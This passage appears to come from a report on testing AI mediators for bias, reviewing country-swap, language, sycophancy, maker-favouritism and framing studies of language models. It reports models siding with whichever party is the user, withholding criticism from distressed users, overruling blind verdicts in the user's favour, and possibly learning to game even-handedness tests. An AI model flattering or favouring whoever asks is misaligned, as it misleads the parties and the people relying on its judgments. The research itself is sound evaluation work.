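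The usual remedy is to resample whole templates. The computer draws ten templates at random, allowing repeats, and recalculates the result. Doing this thousands of times shows how much the result varies. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) treats paraphrases of one question this way, and cites a finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60 per cent too small. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for such comparisons, cites cases where the correct standard error was more than three times the naive one.

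### Country swaps in legal analysis

*Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026), the most complete country-swap study so far, uses nearly all of these precautions. In each of its 61 scenarios, one country's forces commit a serious violation of international law against another country. Of these, 28 involve war crimes, 19 involve crimes against humanity, and the rest concern genocide, aggression and the law of the sea. In one scenario, an air force drops a 2,000-pound bomb on an apartment building to kill a single suspected militant. Each scenario runs once with country A as the aggressor and once with country B. The place names are invented and the events are set in the future.

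The study used 32 pairs of countries. Eight pairs had fought each other since 2020, such as Russia and Ukraine, and eight had a militarised dispute without recent deaths, such as China and the United States. The other sixteen were controls, half of them real pairs with no recent conflict, such as France and Germany, and half invented. The models had four tasks: classify the act in law, defend the aggressor, defend the target, and rate the severity. Seven open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, each answered 800 swapped pairs of prompts, 600 on countries in conflict or tension (called conflict pairs below) and 200 on controls.

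An LLM judge, Claude Opus 4.5, compared the two answers in each pair. It scored their inconsistency from 0 to 3 on five dimensions: loaded language, how serious the harm seemed, depth of argument, the legal standards applied, and who received the blame. Each pair's total could range from 0 to 15. Because the total ignores which party a difference favors, opposite biases do not cancel out, but ordinary noise also raises the total.

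| Model | Conflict pairs | Control pairs | Gap | Conflict pairs with the premise rejected for one country only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 2.95 | 2.45 | 0.50 | 0.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.87 | 2.23 | 0.64 | 1.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 4.53 | 3.75 | 0.78 | 1.5% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 3.78 | 2.90 | 0.88 | 0.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 4.95 | 3.63 | 1.32 | 2.8% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 4.16 | 2.43 | 1.73 | 14.2% |
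| Qwen3.5-122B | 4.96 | 2.85 | 2.11 | 22.3% |

All seven models treated countries in conflict less evenly than the controls, and the 95 per cent interval for each model's gap excludes zero, even with whole templates resampled. Accounting for the controls changes the ranking considerably. GPT-OSS-20B has the third-highest score on conflict pairs but also the highest on controls, which means that much of its score is ordinary inconsistency.

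To measure the noise, Abboud and colleagues reworded the opening line of 100 prompts per model, adding the word "Please", without changing the countries. The judge still gave the two answers an average inconsistency score of 2.54 on the conflict scenarios and 2.25 on the controls. When the countries were swapped in the same scenarios, the averages were 3.78 and 2.82. The swap therefore added 1.24 points for countries in conflict and 0.57 for the controls, and about two-thirds of the 3.78 for conflict pairs would have been there without it.

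The 0.57 may come partly from the size of the edit, since a swap replaces every mention of two countries while the rewording changes one line. The controls have the same kind of edit, so they are a fairer comparison. Subtracting their 0.57 from 1.24 leaves about 0.7 points that seem to come from the particular countries in conflict. That is less than one step on one of the five dimensions. Even with an average this small, the model could still have reached a different legal conclusion in some pairs.

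Some dimensions are noisier than others. Depth of argument had the highest scores, but it scored nearly as high after a rewording (0.94) as after a swap (1.10), so a tester who only counted the arguments on each side would mostly be measuring noise. Loaded language scored about twice as high after a swap (0.62) as after a rewording (0.30).

The Qwen models' gaps are large because the models sometimes disputed the facts or a country's status in only one version of a conflict pair. Qwen3.5-122B did this in 22.3 per cent of pairs and Qwen3.5-397B in 14.2 per cent. For example, Qwen3.5-397B analysed a scenario in which Saudi Arabia dropped a bomb on Yemeni civilians, but when the countries were swapped, it first remarked that Yemen's forces have no such bombs. Without the pairs in which either answer rejected the premise, Qwen3.5-122B's score falls from 4.96 to 3.27, not far above its score of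 2.85 on controls.

That remark about Yemen may be accurate, so the swap may not be valid. Telling the 122B and 397B models to accept the stated facts lowered their scores by 1.08 and 0.58 points, respectively. Even so, a mediator that doubts one party's account and accepts an identical account from the other has treated them differently, whatever its reason.

GPT-OSS-120B has the lowest score on conflict pairs partly because it refused 21 per cent of those prompts. It usually refused both versions of a pair, and the judge counts matching refusals as consistent.

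### Which countries the models favoured

On average, the models treated China and Taiwan least evenly (5.33), followed by Russia and Ukraine (5.24) and Israel and Palestine (4.85). Ethiopia and Eritrea had the lowest score among the conflict pairs, at 2.89, followed by Greece and Turkey at 3.13. The two Qwen models were especially uneven on scenarios involving China.

Abboud and colleagues also counted how many pairs of answers favoured each country. South Korea was favoured over North Korea by 192 pairs to 23, Israel over Iran by 171 to 22, Ukraine over Russia by 176 to 28, and the United States over China by 154 to 48.

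The models treated China and Taiwan the most unevenly, but the differences split 106 to 96, so a signed average would have made the models look nearly impartial between them. The differences for Ethiopia and Eritrea were small but favoured Ethiopia by 115 to 50. A tester who looked only at the size of the inconsistency would have worried about China and Taiwan and overlooked Ethiopia and Eritrea.

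Some of the controls also leaned towards one side. The answers favoured the invented country of Aurelia over Ferrum by 28 to 9, perhaps because "Aurelia" sounds more pleasant. These counts pool seven models and reuse the same templates, so a small lean is only weak evidence.

### Checking the LLM judge

These scores all depend on a language model's reading of two long legal texts, and that model may itself be noisy or biased. When Abboud and colleagues showed Claude the same two answers in the opposite order, it gave the same total only 44 per cent of the time, and the totals differed by 0.83 points on average. They therefore judged every pair in both orders and averaged the scores.

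A second judge, GLM-4.7, then scored all the pairs. It found more inconsistency everywhere, by about 1.5 to 2.2 points on the conflict pairs, but ranked the models in almost the same order. The two judges led to the same statistical conclusion in 19 of 21 comparisons. This suggests that differences between models are more reliable than any single score.

In another check, they replaced the countries' names with "Country X" and "Country Y" before the judge saw the answers. Claude's scores fell by 0.25 points on conflict pairs and 0.05 on invented ones, so knowing the countries had very little effect on how much inconsistency it found. It had more effect on which country Claude thought the answers favoured. In the masked sample, the share of cases favouring the United States over China fell from 79 to 54 per cent, and the share favouring Israel over Iran fell from 87 to 64 per cent. Masking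 also removes clues that a fair reader might use, so this does not prove that the judge was biased, but it does make the lopsided counts for these countries less reliable than they look.

Two master's students scored 50 of the pairs without seeing the judges' verdicts. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement, the students scored 0.75 with each other, while Claude scored 0.50 with them and GLM-4.7 scored 0.33. Half of the 50 were pairs on which the two judges had disagreed most. On the other half, which the researchers picked at random, Claude's agreement with the students was 0.69 and the students' agreement with each other was 0.81. That is good enough for averages over hundreds of pairs, but a party should not rely on the judge's opinion of a single answer.

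It is better to do without a judge where possible. Abboud and colleagues could read the severity ratings, on a scale from 1 to 10, straight from the text. The ratings in the two versions differed by an average of 0.37 points for countries in conflict and 0.22 for controls, which supports the judge's overall finding. A tester can compare figures in a mediator's proposals in the same way, since proposals often contain them. But a tester who wants to score thousands of summaries and questions, which lack such figures, has little choice but to use a judge and check its scores against people's.

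The study has other limits as a guide to mediation. Each model wrote a single answer to a single message, whereas a mediator talks with the parties over many turns. The scenarios leave little doubt about who did wrong, and the tasks are those of a lawyer or a commentator. A mediator that used harsher words for one country's bombing than for another's would have a problem, but the study does not measure what a model would propose to end the fighting. All the prompts were in English.

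### The language of the dispute

Two governments may well write to a mediator in different languages, which can matter as much as their names. Guey and colleagues asked eleven models the same questions in English and Mandarin about seven disputes between the United States and China. The 2026 version of their study includes several closed models, available only through the developer's service. All eleven gave answers more favourable to China in Mandarin, by an average of 0.84 points on the scale from −2 to +2. The shift in Portuguese was only 0.12, so most of the effect is specific to Mandarin.

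Guey and colleagues reverse the question and leave the parties in place. The model has to agree or disagree that an American commitment to defend Taiwan would do more to preserve stability than to undermine it, and then that it would do more to undermine stability than to preserve it. A model that agrees with both has no real position. They convert both answers to the same scale, then use the average as the model's bias and half the difference as its tendency to agree, which they call swing. If agreeing with both statements scores +1 and −1, the bias is zero and the swing is 1. Mistral Small and Qwen3.6 Plus had the same swing, 0.22, but Mistral's bias was close to zero and Qwen's was −0.73.

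The parties never change places, so this is a framing swap and cannot show the kind of partiality a swap test measures. Zero on the scale is only the midpoint between two governments' positions, and the evidence may support one of them on some questions. The language shift is easier to interpret because a question has the same right answer in English and Mandarin.

Bladon and Bent did swap the countries, in 79 conflict scenarios run in English, French and Chinese. They asked which country had acted more justifiably and which had acted less justifiably, and based their main results on the 31 scenarios where the models' preferences usually reversed as they should. Using 75 of the 79 did not change the direction of the results. Chinese prompts moved five of seven models toward China and two away from it, a split that could easily be due to chance. So the shift that Guey and colleagues found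 in every model may not extend to judgments about who was in the right. The two studies also used different models, and Bladon and Bent's were all small open-weight ones.

For Mistral, a Chinese account of the events with an English question had nearly the same effect as a prompt entirely in Chinese, while an English account with a Chinese question changed the answer less. If that holds for other models, the language of the parties' submissions could affect a mediator's answer even when its own instructions are always in English. A tester can separate the effect of language from that of the name by running the swap with each party's case in each language.

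None of these three country studies gives a closed frontier model the same dispute with the parties exchanged. Abboud and colleagues used only open-weight models so that others could reproduce the results. Guey and colleagues tested closed models, including GPT-5.3-chat, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.3, but with questions about policy. Swapping the parties is technically possible with such models, but it takes more runs. Researchers can often read an open-weight model's exact probabilities for "yes" and "no" from a single run. If a company does not release those probabilities for its model, researchers have to estimate them by asking the same question hundreds of times.

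## Favouring the party that asks, or the company that built the model

A party can have an advantage because it is the one writing to the mediator, because its staff wrote the mediator's instructions, or because it built the model. These advantages are separate from the party's name and its role in the dispute, and a swap test can miss them, as it did in the quota dispute, where the same role always wrote to the mediator. A tester therefore has to vary each of these relations separately.

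Most of the evidence concerns sycophancy, a model's tendency to side with the person talking to it. This evidence comes from quarrels between roommates, neighbours and relatives, in which the models took sides or commented but did not mediate.

### Sixty quarrels between "me" and "them"

Christian and Mazor drew their 60 disputes from 15 categories, including overhanging trees, unpaid loans and child custody. For each dispute, they fixed a set of facts and wrote one account from each side. Every prompt contained both accounts in full. The prompts for a given dispute differed only in the order of the accounts and in which one was labelled "my side" and which "their side". The model had to answer with one word, "You" or "Them". Christian and Mazor tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, and GPT-4.1, a commercial model from OpenAI. Newer models have since replaced both.

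They measured how strongly each model leaned rather than counting its answers. They took the probabilities the model gave to the two words and calculated the log odds, which is the natural logarithm of their ratio, measured in logits. At 0 logits the two words are equally likely, and each additional logit multiplies the odds by about 2.7. A lean of 1 logit means a 73 per cent chance of the favoured word, 3 logits means 95 per cent, and 5 logits means 99.3 per cent.

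Making a party the user raised the log odds of the model siding with that party by an average of 16.10 logits for Qwen2.5 and 9.34 for GPT-4.1. Suppose two neighbours have equally good cases, and half of GPT-4.1's shift, 4.67 logits, favours whichever of them is the user. GPT-4.1 would then side with a given neighbour 99.1 per cent of the time when he is the user and 0.9 per cent of the time when the other neighbour is.

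A shift of this size does not always change the verdict. If one neighbour has a much stronger case, the model might lean toward him by 12 logits when he asks and by 2.66 when the other neighbour asks, so it would nearly always side with him either way. The lean also varied between disputes. Qwen2.5 leaned toward the user in all 60, while GPT-4.1 did so on average but leaned against the user in a minority of them.

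Telling the models to behave differently did not solve the problem. Christian and Mazor tried three instructions: not to be sycophantic, to ignore which party was the user, and to answer as if the model did not know which party was the user. Qwen2.5 still shifted toward the user by more than 11 logits under each of them. GPT-4.1 still shifted toward the user by between 2.5 and 6.6 logits under the last two, but the instruction not to be sycophantic turned it against the user, by an average of 5.94 logits. Under that instruction, in the example of the evenly matched neighbours, GPT-4.1 would side with a neighbour about 5 per cent of the time when he asked and 95 per cent of the time when his opponent did.

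An operator who adds "be neutral" to a mediator's instructions, as Hale and Gratch did, has to run the test again with that sentence in place, because it may have no effect or may make the mediator penalise whichever party opened the conversation.

### Asking a copy that does not know who the user is

Christian and Mazor suspected that the models failed because they could not work out what they would have said without the biasing information. They tested this with 65 yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan. When the prompts mentioned the person's race and gender, GPT-4.1's answers differed by an average of 3.85 logits from its answers to the same prompts without those details. When they asked the model what it would have decided if it had not known the person's race and gender, the average difference grew to 9.24 logits.

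Later in the same conversation, they also gave the model a version of the text without race and gender and told it to consider only that version. This removed the significant differences between groups, but GPT-4.1's answers were still 7.25 logits away from those it gave when it did not know race and gender. A mediator that has already read the parties' names probably can't set them aside on request either.

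Starting a new conversation avoids the difficulty, because a fresh copy of the model never receives the information. Christian and Mazor gave each model a tool for sending a prompt to such a copy and reading the reply. In the disputes, Qwen2.5 almost never used the tool, and GPT-4.1 used it in roughly 20 to 70 per cent of runs, depending on the instruction. When the models did use it, they often sent the copy too little information. The researchers therefore wrote the blinded prompts themselves. They replaced "my side" and "their side" with random letters, such as "Person D's side" and "Person Q's side", and showed the model the copy's verdict before the model gave its own.

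GPT-4.1 followed the copy in 79 per cent of cases overall. The rate was 83 per cent when the copy had sided with the user and 76 per cent when it had sided against the user. For Qwen2.5, the paper reports 85 per cent overall, but 94 per cent when the copy had sided with the user and 89 per cent when it had sided against the user. The overall rate cannot be lower than both of the others, so at least one of these figures must be wrong.

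Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes "knowingly sycophantic", since they were shown a blind verdict and overruled it in the user's favour. GPT-4.1's figures support a weaker claim. It overruled 24 per cent of the verdicts unfavourable to the user, but also 17 per cent of the favourable ones, so sycophancy cannot explain all of the overruling. The 7-point gap is evidence that the user's identity affected the answer, but it is not good evidence about whether the model knew why it overruled a verdict.

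Consulting the copy greatly reduced the bias, although both models still leaned significantly toward the user. An operator could go further and pass on the copy's verdict unchanged, leaving the model that knows the parties to handle only the conversation. One advantage of letting that model make the final decision is that each time it overrules the copy, there is a written record that a party or an auditor can read. In either case, replacing "me" with a letter hides only who is asking, and the facts of a dispute between two governments may still reveal who they are.

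### Telling both sides they did nothing wrong

A model can also favour whoever is asking when it has only that person's account. ELEPHANT, a test that Cheng and colleagues published in 2025, checks for this with posts from "Am I the Asshole", a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether the writer was at fault. The test takes posts where readers found the writer not at fault and pairs each with a version of the same conflict told by the other party. The model judges each version separately. If it finds neither writer at fault, ELEPHANT counts the pair as moral sycophancy.

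In one version of a pair, a 15-year-old is angry that their mother went out for drinks without making dinner. In the other, the mother asks about a much-needed night out with her coworkers. One model told each of them that they were not at fault.

This is weaker evidence of favouritism than the "me" and "them" test, because the two versions differ in more than the labels. Each writer chooses what to mention, and a model that treats both accounts as true may clear both writers without favouring the user, as might a careful human who had heard only one side. Clearing both is sometimes correct, because nobody is at fault. A model can also score badly even if its answers don't depend on who the user is. If it cleared 60 per cent of writers at random, it would clear both sides in 36 per cent of conflicts. A tester should therefore also report how often the model blames both sides, and how it answers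 when the writer is somebody other than the user.

Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, ran 1,000 of these pairs on four commercial models in May 2026. They tested each model through its API, the programming interface that developers and most researchers use, and through the website that the public uses, where they repeated every prompt three times. The table gives the percentage of conflicts in which the model cleared both sides.

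| Model | API | Public website |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.1% | 20.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.1% | 38.3% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20.4% | 44.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82.3% | 43.0% |

Random variation probably doesn't explain these gaps. On the website, the three repetitions gave the same result for 91 per cent of the pairs, and setting the API's temperature to zero (possible for every model except ChatGPT) did not change the direction of any difference. The rates may soon be out of date, however. OpenAI replaced GPT-5.3 as ChatGPT's default model on 5 May, so the researchers, who were still collecting data, had to select the older model by hand.

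A public website usually adds its own instructions, safety filters and memory to the model. Klem and Peters suggest that companies write those instructions to make the product warm and supportive, which could make it more sycophantic, but they could not identify the cause from their experiment. DeepSeek's model cleared both sides almost twice as often through the API as on the company's website. They suggest that Chinese culture's emphasis on harmony may help explain the website's lower rate, but this seems doubtful because the same company runs both.

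ELEPHANT also measures whether a model validates the user's feelings, softens criticism and accepts the user's framing. These three measures are less useful here because they depend on an LLM judge, whereas for moral sycophancy the researchers only had to record the model's verdicts. When two people scored 100 of the same responses, the judge's agreement with each of them was only 0.19 to 0.34, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

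A swap test of an AI mediator run through an API may be a poor guide to a product that gives the same model different instructions, so the tester has to test the finished product. If one party supplies that product, its staff may also have written the instructions. None of these experiments let a disputing party write the instructions, but a tester could run the same dispute once with X's set-up and once with Y's, and compare what each role gets.

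### Where the habit comes from

Developers usually train a model first to predict text, then on example answers to instructions, and finally on pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. Researchers have often blamed this last stage, called preference training, for models' tendency to favour the party that asks, because people tend to prefer answers that agree with them.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested that explanation in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, using three small models whose developers had released a copy from each training stage. On each of three sets of sycophancy tests, including ELEPHANT, the models' average sycophancy scores after instruction training were already at least 92 per cent of their scores after preference training. Those averages leave out the test with paired conflicts, which the paper reports separately. The table gives the percentage of 1,591 pairs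 in which each model cleared both sides.

| Model | After instruction training | After preference training | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 71.0% | 47.0% | 60.5% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 81.1% | 87.6% | 87.5% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 97.5% | 99.4% | 99.7% |

Preference training lowered the rate in one model and raised it slightly in the other two, so it does not look like the main source. It is harder to tell whether instruction training was. Before it, OLMo cleared both sides in 98.6 per cent of pairs and SmolLM3 in 0.1 per cent, but Yang, Zehr and colleagues found that each of these early versions gave almost the same answer to every post. The final Tülu model cleared 99.4 per cent of the writers whom Reddit's readers had found at fault, so its score of 99.7 per cent may also reflect a fixed answer more than sycophancy. SmolLM3's final rate may be too low, because it gave no readable verdict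 on about 17 per cent of the single posts and the test counts such answers as not sycophantic.

Preference training could still be indirectly responsible, because larger models that had been through it wrote many of the example answers used in instruction training. Either way, a developer who wants a less sycophantic mediator would have to look at the example answers as well as the preferences.

### What the mediator tells each party in private

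In a private session, one party is the user and the other is absent. The mediator may need to tell the user that their case is weak, which a sycophantic model tends to avoid.

Li, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, gave seven models 200 posts from the same Reddit forum. They first asked for comments on "the narrator's actions", as if someone else had written the post, and then sent the post alone, as if the user had written it. In one post, a juror recognises the defendant as a bully from college, keeps quiet about it and pushes the jury to convict. A model called this highly unethical and possibly illegal when commenting on a stranger, but told the juror that disclosing the connection might have been beneficial.

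When a model had judged the writer to be in the wrong, it often dropped that judgment in its reply to the user. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so for 27.7 per cent of such posts and Llama 3.3 70B for 46.3 per cent, with the other models in between. The reverse was rare. Llama added criticism in its replies to 4.0 per cent of the posts it had first excused, and Claude never did.

Part of this drop may be unrelated to sycophancy. The models were asked to comment in the first condition but not in the second, and they may not give a verdict unless asked. A fairer comparison would have the user ask the model to comment on "my actions".

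A second result is less open to this objection because it compares user-facing replies with each other. Telling the model that the user had been feeling lonely raised the share of criticisms it withheld by an average of 12.9 percentage points. Mentioning distress raised the share by 10.3 points and mentioning joy by 7.8, so some of the increase may come from mentioning any feeling. Claude changed little when the information was in its background instructions, but it withheld 16 points more criticism when the user described the distress directly. If mediators behave similarly, a party that talks about its distress in a private session will hear less about the weaknesses of its case.

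Whether a claim is written in the first or third person may matter too. In *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), Wang, Li and colleagues added a wrong opinion to multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. When the user wrote "I believe the right answer is…", seven small models chose that answer 63.7 per cent of the time on average. The models agreed less often when the prompt attributed the opinion to other people ("They believe…"). Claiming to be a beginner or a professor made little difference, at most 4.4 percentage points for any model.

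These were factual questions with one right answer, and the models are old, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a dispute. The direction of the effect is still relevant to private sessions, where the party present says "we delivered on time" and the mediator knows the other side's case only as "they say the ferry was late". An operator could rewrite every submission in the third person ("the shipyard says that it delivered on time"), and a tester could measure whether this narrows the gap.

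A mediator that is sycophantic toward each party in turn can do damage that a names-only swap will not reveal. Suppose that in the dispute over the late ferry, the mediator privately tells the shipyard that a discount of 6 per cent would be reasonable, and tells the operator that 14 per cent would be. Each party becomes more confident, and a compromise at 10 per cent now looks like a loss to both. If the tester swaps the Danish and Greek companies' names, the shipyard still hears 6 per cent and the operator still hears 14, so the identity effect is zero.

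The tester can find the problem by asking the same question in both sessions, with the same facts in the prompt, and comparing the answers. The facts have to match because a real mediator may have learned something confidential from one side, which would be a good reason to give different advice. In this example the gap is 8 percentage points. A third run, in which a clerk who works for neither company asks the question, shows how much of the gap comes from favouring each side. If the clerk hears 9 per cent, the mediator shifts its answer by 3 points in the shipyard's favour and by 5 in the operator's.

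### When an AI developer is a party

If two AI developers are in dispute, one of them may have built the mediator. The mediator could favour that developer because of how the developer trained it to behave, or because of the text about both companies in its training data. The closest evidence comes from code review and is limited.

In a small experiment in 2026, an independent researcher asked three open-weight models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B and Google's Gemma 4 31B, to review short pieces of Python code. Each piece had a correct version and a version with one bug. The reviewing model could accept the code or test it. Testing took three minutes, and accepting a bug wasted two hours. The researcher kept the code the same and changed only the line naming the AI model that had supposedly submitted it.

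gpt-oss seemed to favour its maker, OpenAI. Any name made it more cautious, but OpenAI's names did so the least. Google's Gemma names did so the most, changing 34 of 126 decisions from accepting to testing. With English instructions, Qwen instead favoured every Anthropic name over every name from its own family. It was 5.6 percentage points less likely to accept code under its own family's names than under those of other developers it recognised. This difference almost disappeared with Polish instructions. None of the three reviewers consistently favoured developers from its own country.

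The experiment showed no sign that models generally favour their makers, though it could easily have missed such a tendency. It used 63 pairs of code samples, all written by one model, and the researcher personally checked only ten. The reviewers answered without the step-by-step reasoning that many models now use, and gpt-oss recognised only a few of the names. The swap may also not be entirely valid, because a programmer's track record is some evidence about whether their code contains a bug.

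A tester who finds that a mediator favours its maker still has to separate loyalty from reputation, and can do so by using a mediator from each side. Suppose developers A and B disagree about how many inspection visits a year one of them must accept. A's model proposes 6 visits when A is the inspected party and 10 when B is, which favours A by 4. B's model proposes 7 for A and 9 for B, which also favours A, by 2. Let *g* be the advantage that both models give A because of its reputation, and *m* the advantage that each model gives its own maker. Then

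*g* + *m* = 4 and *g* − *m* = 2

so *g* is 3 visits and *m* is 1. A tester who had run only A's model might have put all 4 visits down to loyalty.

This calculation assumes that both models have the same opinion of A and B, and that each favours its maker equally. The first assumption is doubtful because the three reviewers in the code experiment ranked the developers quite differently, and any clear correlation between two reviewers' rankings was negative. The tester would get a better idea of how much opinions of A and B vary by using models from several developers that have no part in the dispute.

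The tester can also keep the same model and change which company the instructions name as its maker, A in one run and B in another. If the proposals favour whichever company is named as the maker, leaving out who built the model may remove much of the effect. If A's model favours A whatever the instructions say, the preference probably came from training, and B has good reason to ask for a mediator that neither company built.

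## Framing, status and the need to respond to relevant facts

Even a mediator that ignores who the parties are may favour the one that describes its case more skilfully or quotes the more eminent expert. Testers check for this with a framing swap, which changes the wording, tone or stated source of a prompt but not the facts of the dispute. In the ferry dispute, "nine of the ten pumps passed inspection" and "one of the ten pumps failed inspection" report the same result, so the mediator should propose the same discount either way.

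The evidence on framing comes from hiring, lending, politics and criminal law, not from mediation. Some of it also raises the opposite worry, that a model may ignore wording and status because it ignores most of what it is told.

### Credentials and wording

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Names Change Verdicts*, compared three kinds of swap with a test they call ICE-Guard. They assembled 3,000 short cases, a hundred for each kind of swap in each of ten fields, such as hiring, lending and finance. The first kind changed a name (from "James Smith" to "Jamal Washington"), the second changed a credential (a study came from a community college instead of Harvard Medical School), and the third changed the wording (from "95% of patients survived" to "5% of patients died"). The researchers tested eleven models, each on only about 300 of the cases, and counted how often the decision changed.

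On average, the models changed 2.2 per cent of their decisions after a name swap, 5.8 per cent after a credential swap and 5.0 per cent after a wording swap. Basu and Chakraborty suggest that developers have trained models not to react to race and gender but have paid less attention to credentials and wording.

That may be true, but these averages are weak evidence for it. About 5 per cent of decisions also changed when Basu and Chakraborty altered only the punctuation or replaced one word with a synonym. On average, credentials and wording changed hardly more decisions than these trivial edits did, and names changed fewer. A synonym is unlikely to have more effect than a name, so the baseline is probably only approximate.

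Much of the difference comes from finance, where the models changed 22.6 per cent of their decisions after a credential swap and 20.4 per cent after a wording swap. Without finance, the averages would be 1.9 per cent for names, 3.9 for credentials and 3.3 for wording. The only other result clearly above the baseline was for credentials in hiring, at 10.9 per cent.

Some of the changes in finance may also have been reasonable. In one example, a company's accounts stay the same, but the advice to buy its shares comes first from JP Morgan's top-rated analyst for the sector and then from a retail investor's blog. The analyst may know things that the accounts leave out, so a model that moves from "buy" to "hold" isn't necessarily biased by status. A mediator should likewise give more weight to a naval architect's report on the ferry than to a passenger's. A credential swap is valid only if the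 prompt already contains everything the expert's opinion could add, such as the full measurements. Wording swaps are less open to this objection, because 95 per cent survival and 5 per cent mortality are the same fact.

Invented cases may understate the problem. Basu and Chakraborty also built 300 prompts from American criminal records and gave them to GPT-5.2. It changed 7.5 per cent of its decisions after a name swap (compared with 2 per cent on the invented cases), 14 per cent after a credential swap (compared with 6) and 16 per cent after a wording swap (compared with 3). The 14 and 16 per cent figures come from only 50 pairs each, but both confidence intervals lie entirely above 5 per cent.

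### The same text from different authors

Mediators usually know which party a proposal came from. *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025) tested whether a stated author affects a model's judgment. Four models wrote 4,800 statements on 24 contested topics, then rated their agreement with each statement from 0 to 100 per cent. The prompt either named no author or attributed the statement to a person, to someone from China, France or the United States, or to a language model.

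When the prompt named no author, average agreement was above 90 per cent whichever model wrote the statements and whichever rated them. Attributing a statement to "a person from China" lowered all four models' agreement. DeepSeek Reasoner, which a Chinese company built, had the largest drop, at 6.2 per cent overall and 24.4 per cent on international politics. On international politics, Grok 2's agreement fell by 14.2 per cent and o3-mini's by 2.6 per cent. Mistral's fell by 4.5 per cent, which could be due to chance.

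DeepSeek's agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence was 85 per cent when the statement came from "a person" and 0 per cent when it came from "a person from China". DeepSeek explained that a Chinese person should be expected to support the One-China principle. The model seems to have been reacting to a mismatch between the author and the opinion, as models may have done when researchers put false country labels on accounts of history. This would also help explain why the effect depended on the topic. On the war in Gaza, naming a Chinese author slightly raised DeepSeek's agreement.

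A mismatch between a statement and the usual position of the party it is attributed to may be a reason to doubt who wrote it, but it is no reason to think worse of the argument. A mediator that marks the argument down for this could penalise a party for compromising. For example, if a government known for its hard line offers to share a river valley, the mediator might rate the offer lower because it is out of character.

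A tester can check whether the source of a proposal affects the mediator's judgment by attributing the same terms to X, to Y and to nobody. The University of Zurich's *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias* recommends a simpler version, asking the same question with and without the source. The tester must ask whether the terms are fair. If the tester asks instead whether both parties would accept them, the source is relevant, because a party that proposes terms is presumably willing to accept them.

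A tester could also present the terms as the mediator's own first draft. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) gave eight models moral dilemmas and found that a position generally influenced the models more when the prompt described it as their own earlier answer.

### Requests from opposing political sides

AI developers use a related method to measure political bias. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test that sends a model two requests on the same topic from opposing political perspectives, for example about Democratic and Republican health policy. The test has 1,350 pairs on 150 topics. An LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, checks whether the two answers are equally helpful, whether they acknowledge the other side's arguments and whether the model refuses either request.

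In November 2025, the scores for even-handedness, Anthropic's term for equal helpfulness, were 97 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 for Grok 4, 95 for Claude Opus 4.1, 94 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89 for GPT-5 and 66 for Llama 4. The judge was also one of the models tested. GPT-5, acting as a second judge, agreed with it on 92 per cent of pairs. The two disagreed most about Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair as even-handed when one answer was neutral in tone but did not do what the user had asked.

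The comparison between companies' models is less reliable than the agreement between judges. Anthropic tested its own models with their public instructions, which tell them to be even-handed, but tested GPT-5 and Gemini without such instructions.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics. The five range from a charged liberal version to a charged conservative one, with a neutral version in the middle. GPT-5 thinking scores each answer separately, from 0 for no bias to 1. It looks for five faults:

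- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's slant
- giving political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more fully than the other
- refusing without good reason

In October 2025, OpenAI reported bias scores of up to 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and said that its GPT-5 models scored about 30 per cent lower. Strongly worded liberal questions affected the models more than strongly worded conservative ones. These scores are hard to interpret on their own, because even the example answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity scored above zero.

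Both companies evaluated their own models, and users may judge those models differently. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports on research by Andrew Hall and two co-authors, who found that users overwhelmingly saw some of the most popular models as leaning left. A small change to the prompt made many of the models more neutral.

The bigger difficulty for a mediator is that these tests change the substance of the request as well as its wording. OpenAI's questions about the American border include one about why the country is funding "racist border militarization" and another about the biggest costs of an open border. Good answers to those questions would contain different facts. Anthropic's judge checks whether the evidence in both answers is similarly strong, but one position may have much better evidence behind it. A mediator trained to score well on such a test could learn to make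 a weak claim sound as strong as a good one.

### A formalist judge

The best-known evidence of a model ignoring sympathy comes from criminal law. Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, gave American federal judges an appeal based on a real war-crimes case. They varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether a weak precedent supported the lower court's decision. This made four versions, and each judge decided one.

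Law professors predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant. The precedent had no detectable effect, while the rates at which judges upheld the decision differed by 45 per cent between the two defendants. In their written reasons, the judges discussed precedent and policy and did not mention the defendant's character. *Can law students replace judges in experiments of judicial decision making* (2024) reports that 91 law students in the same experiment did the opposite of the 31 judges, following the law rather than sympathy.

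In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave the same case to GPT-4o, which behaved like the students. Tech.co's *Study: AI Judges Influenced by Legal Precedent, Not Sympathy* reports that the model followed precedent over 90 per cent of the time and the students 85 per cent. It also reports that sympathy swayed the judges 65 per cent of the time, but nobody could have measured that, because no judge decided both versions of the case.

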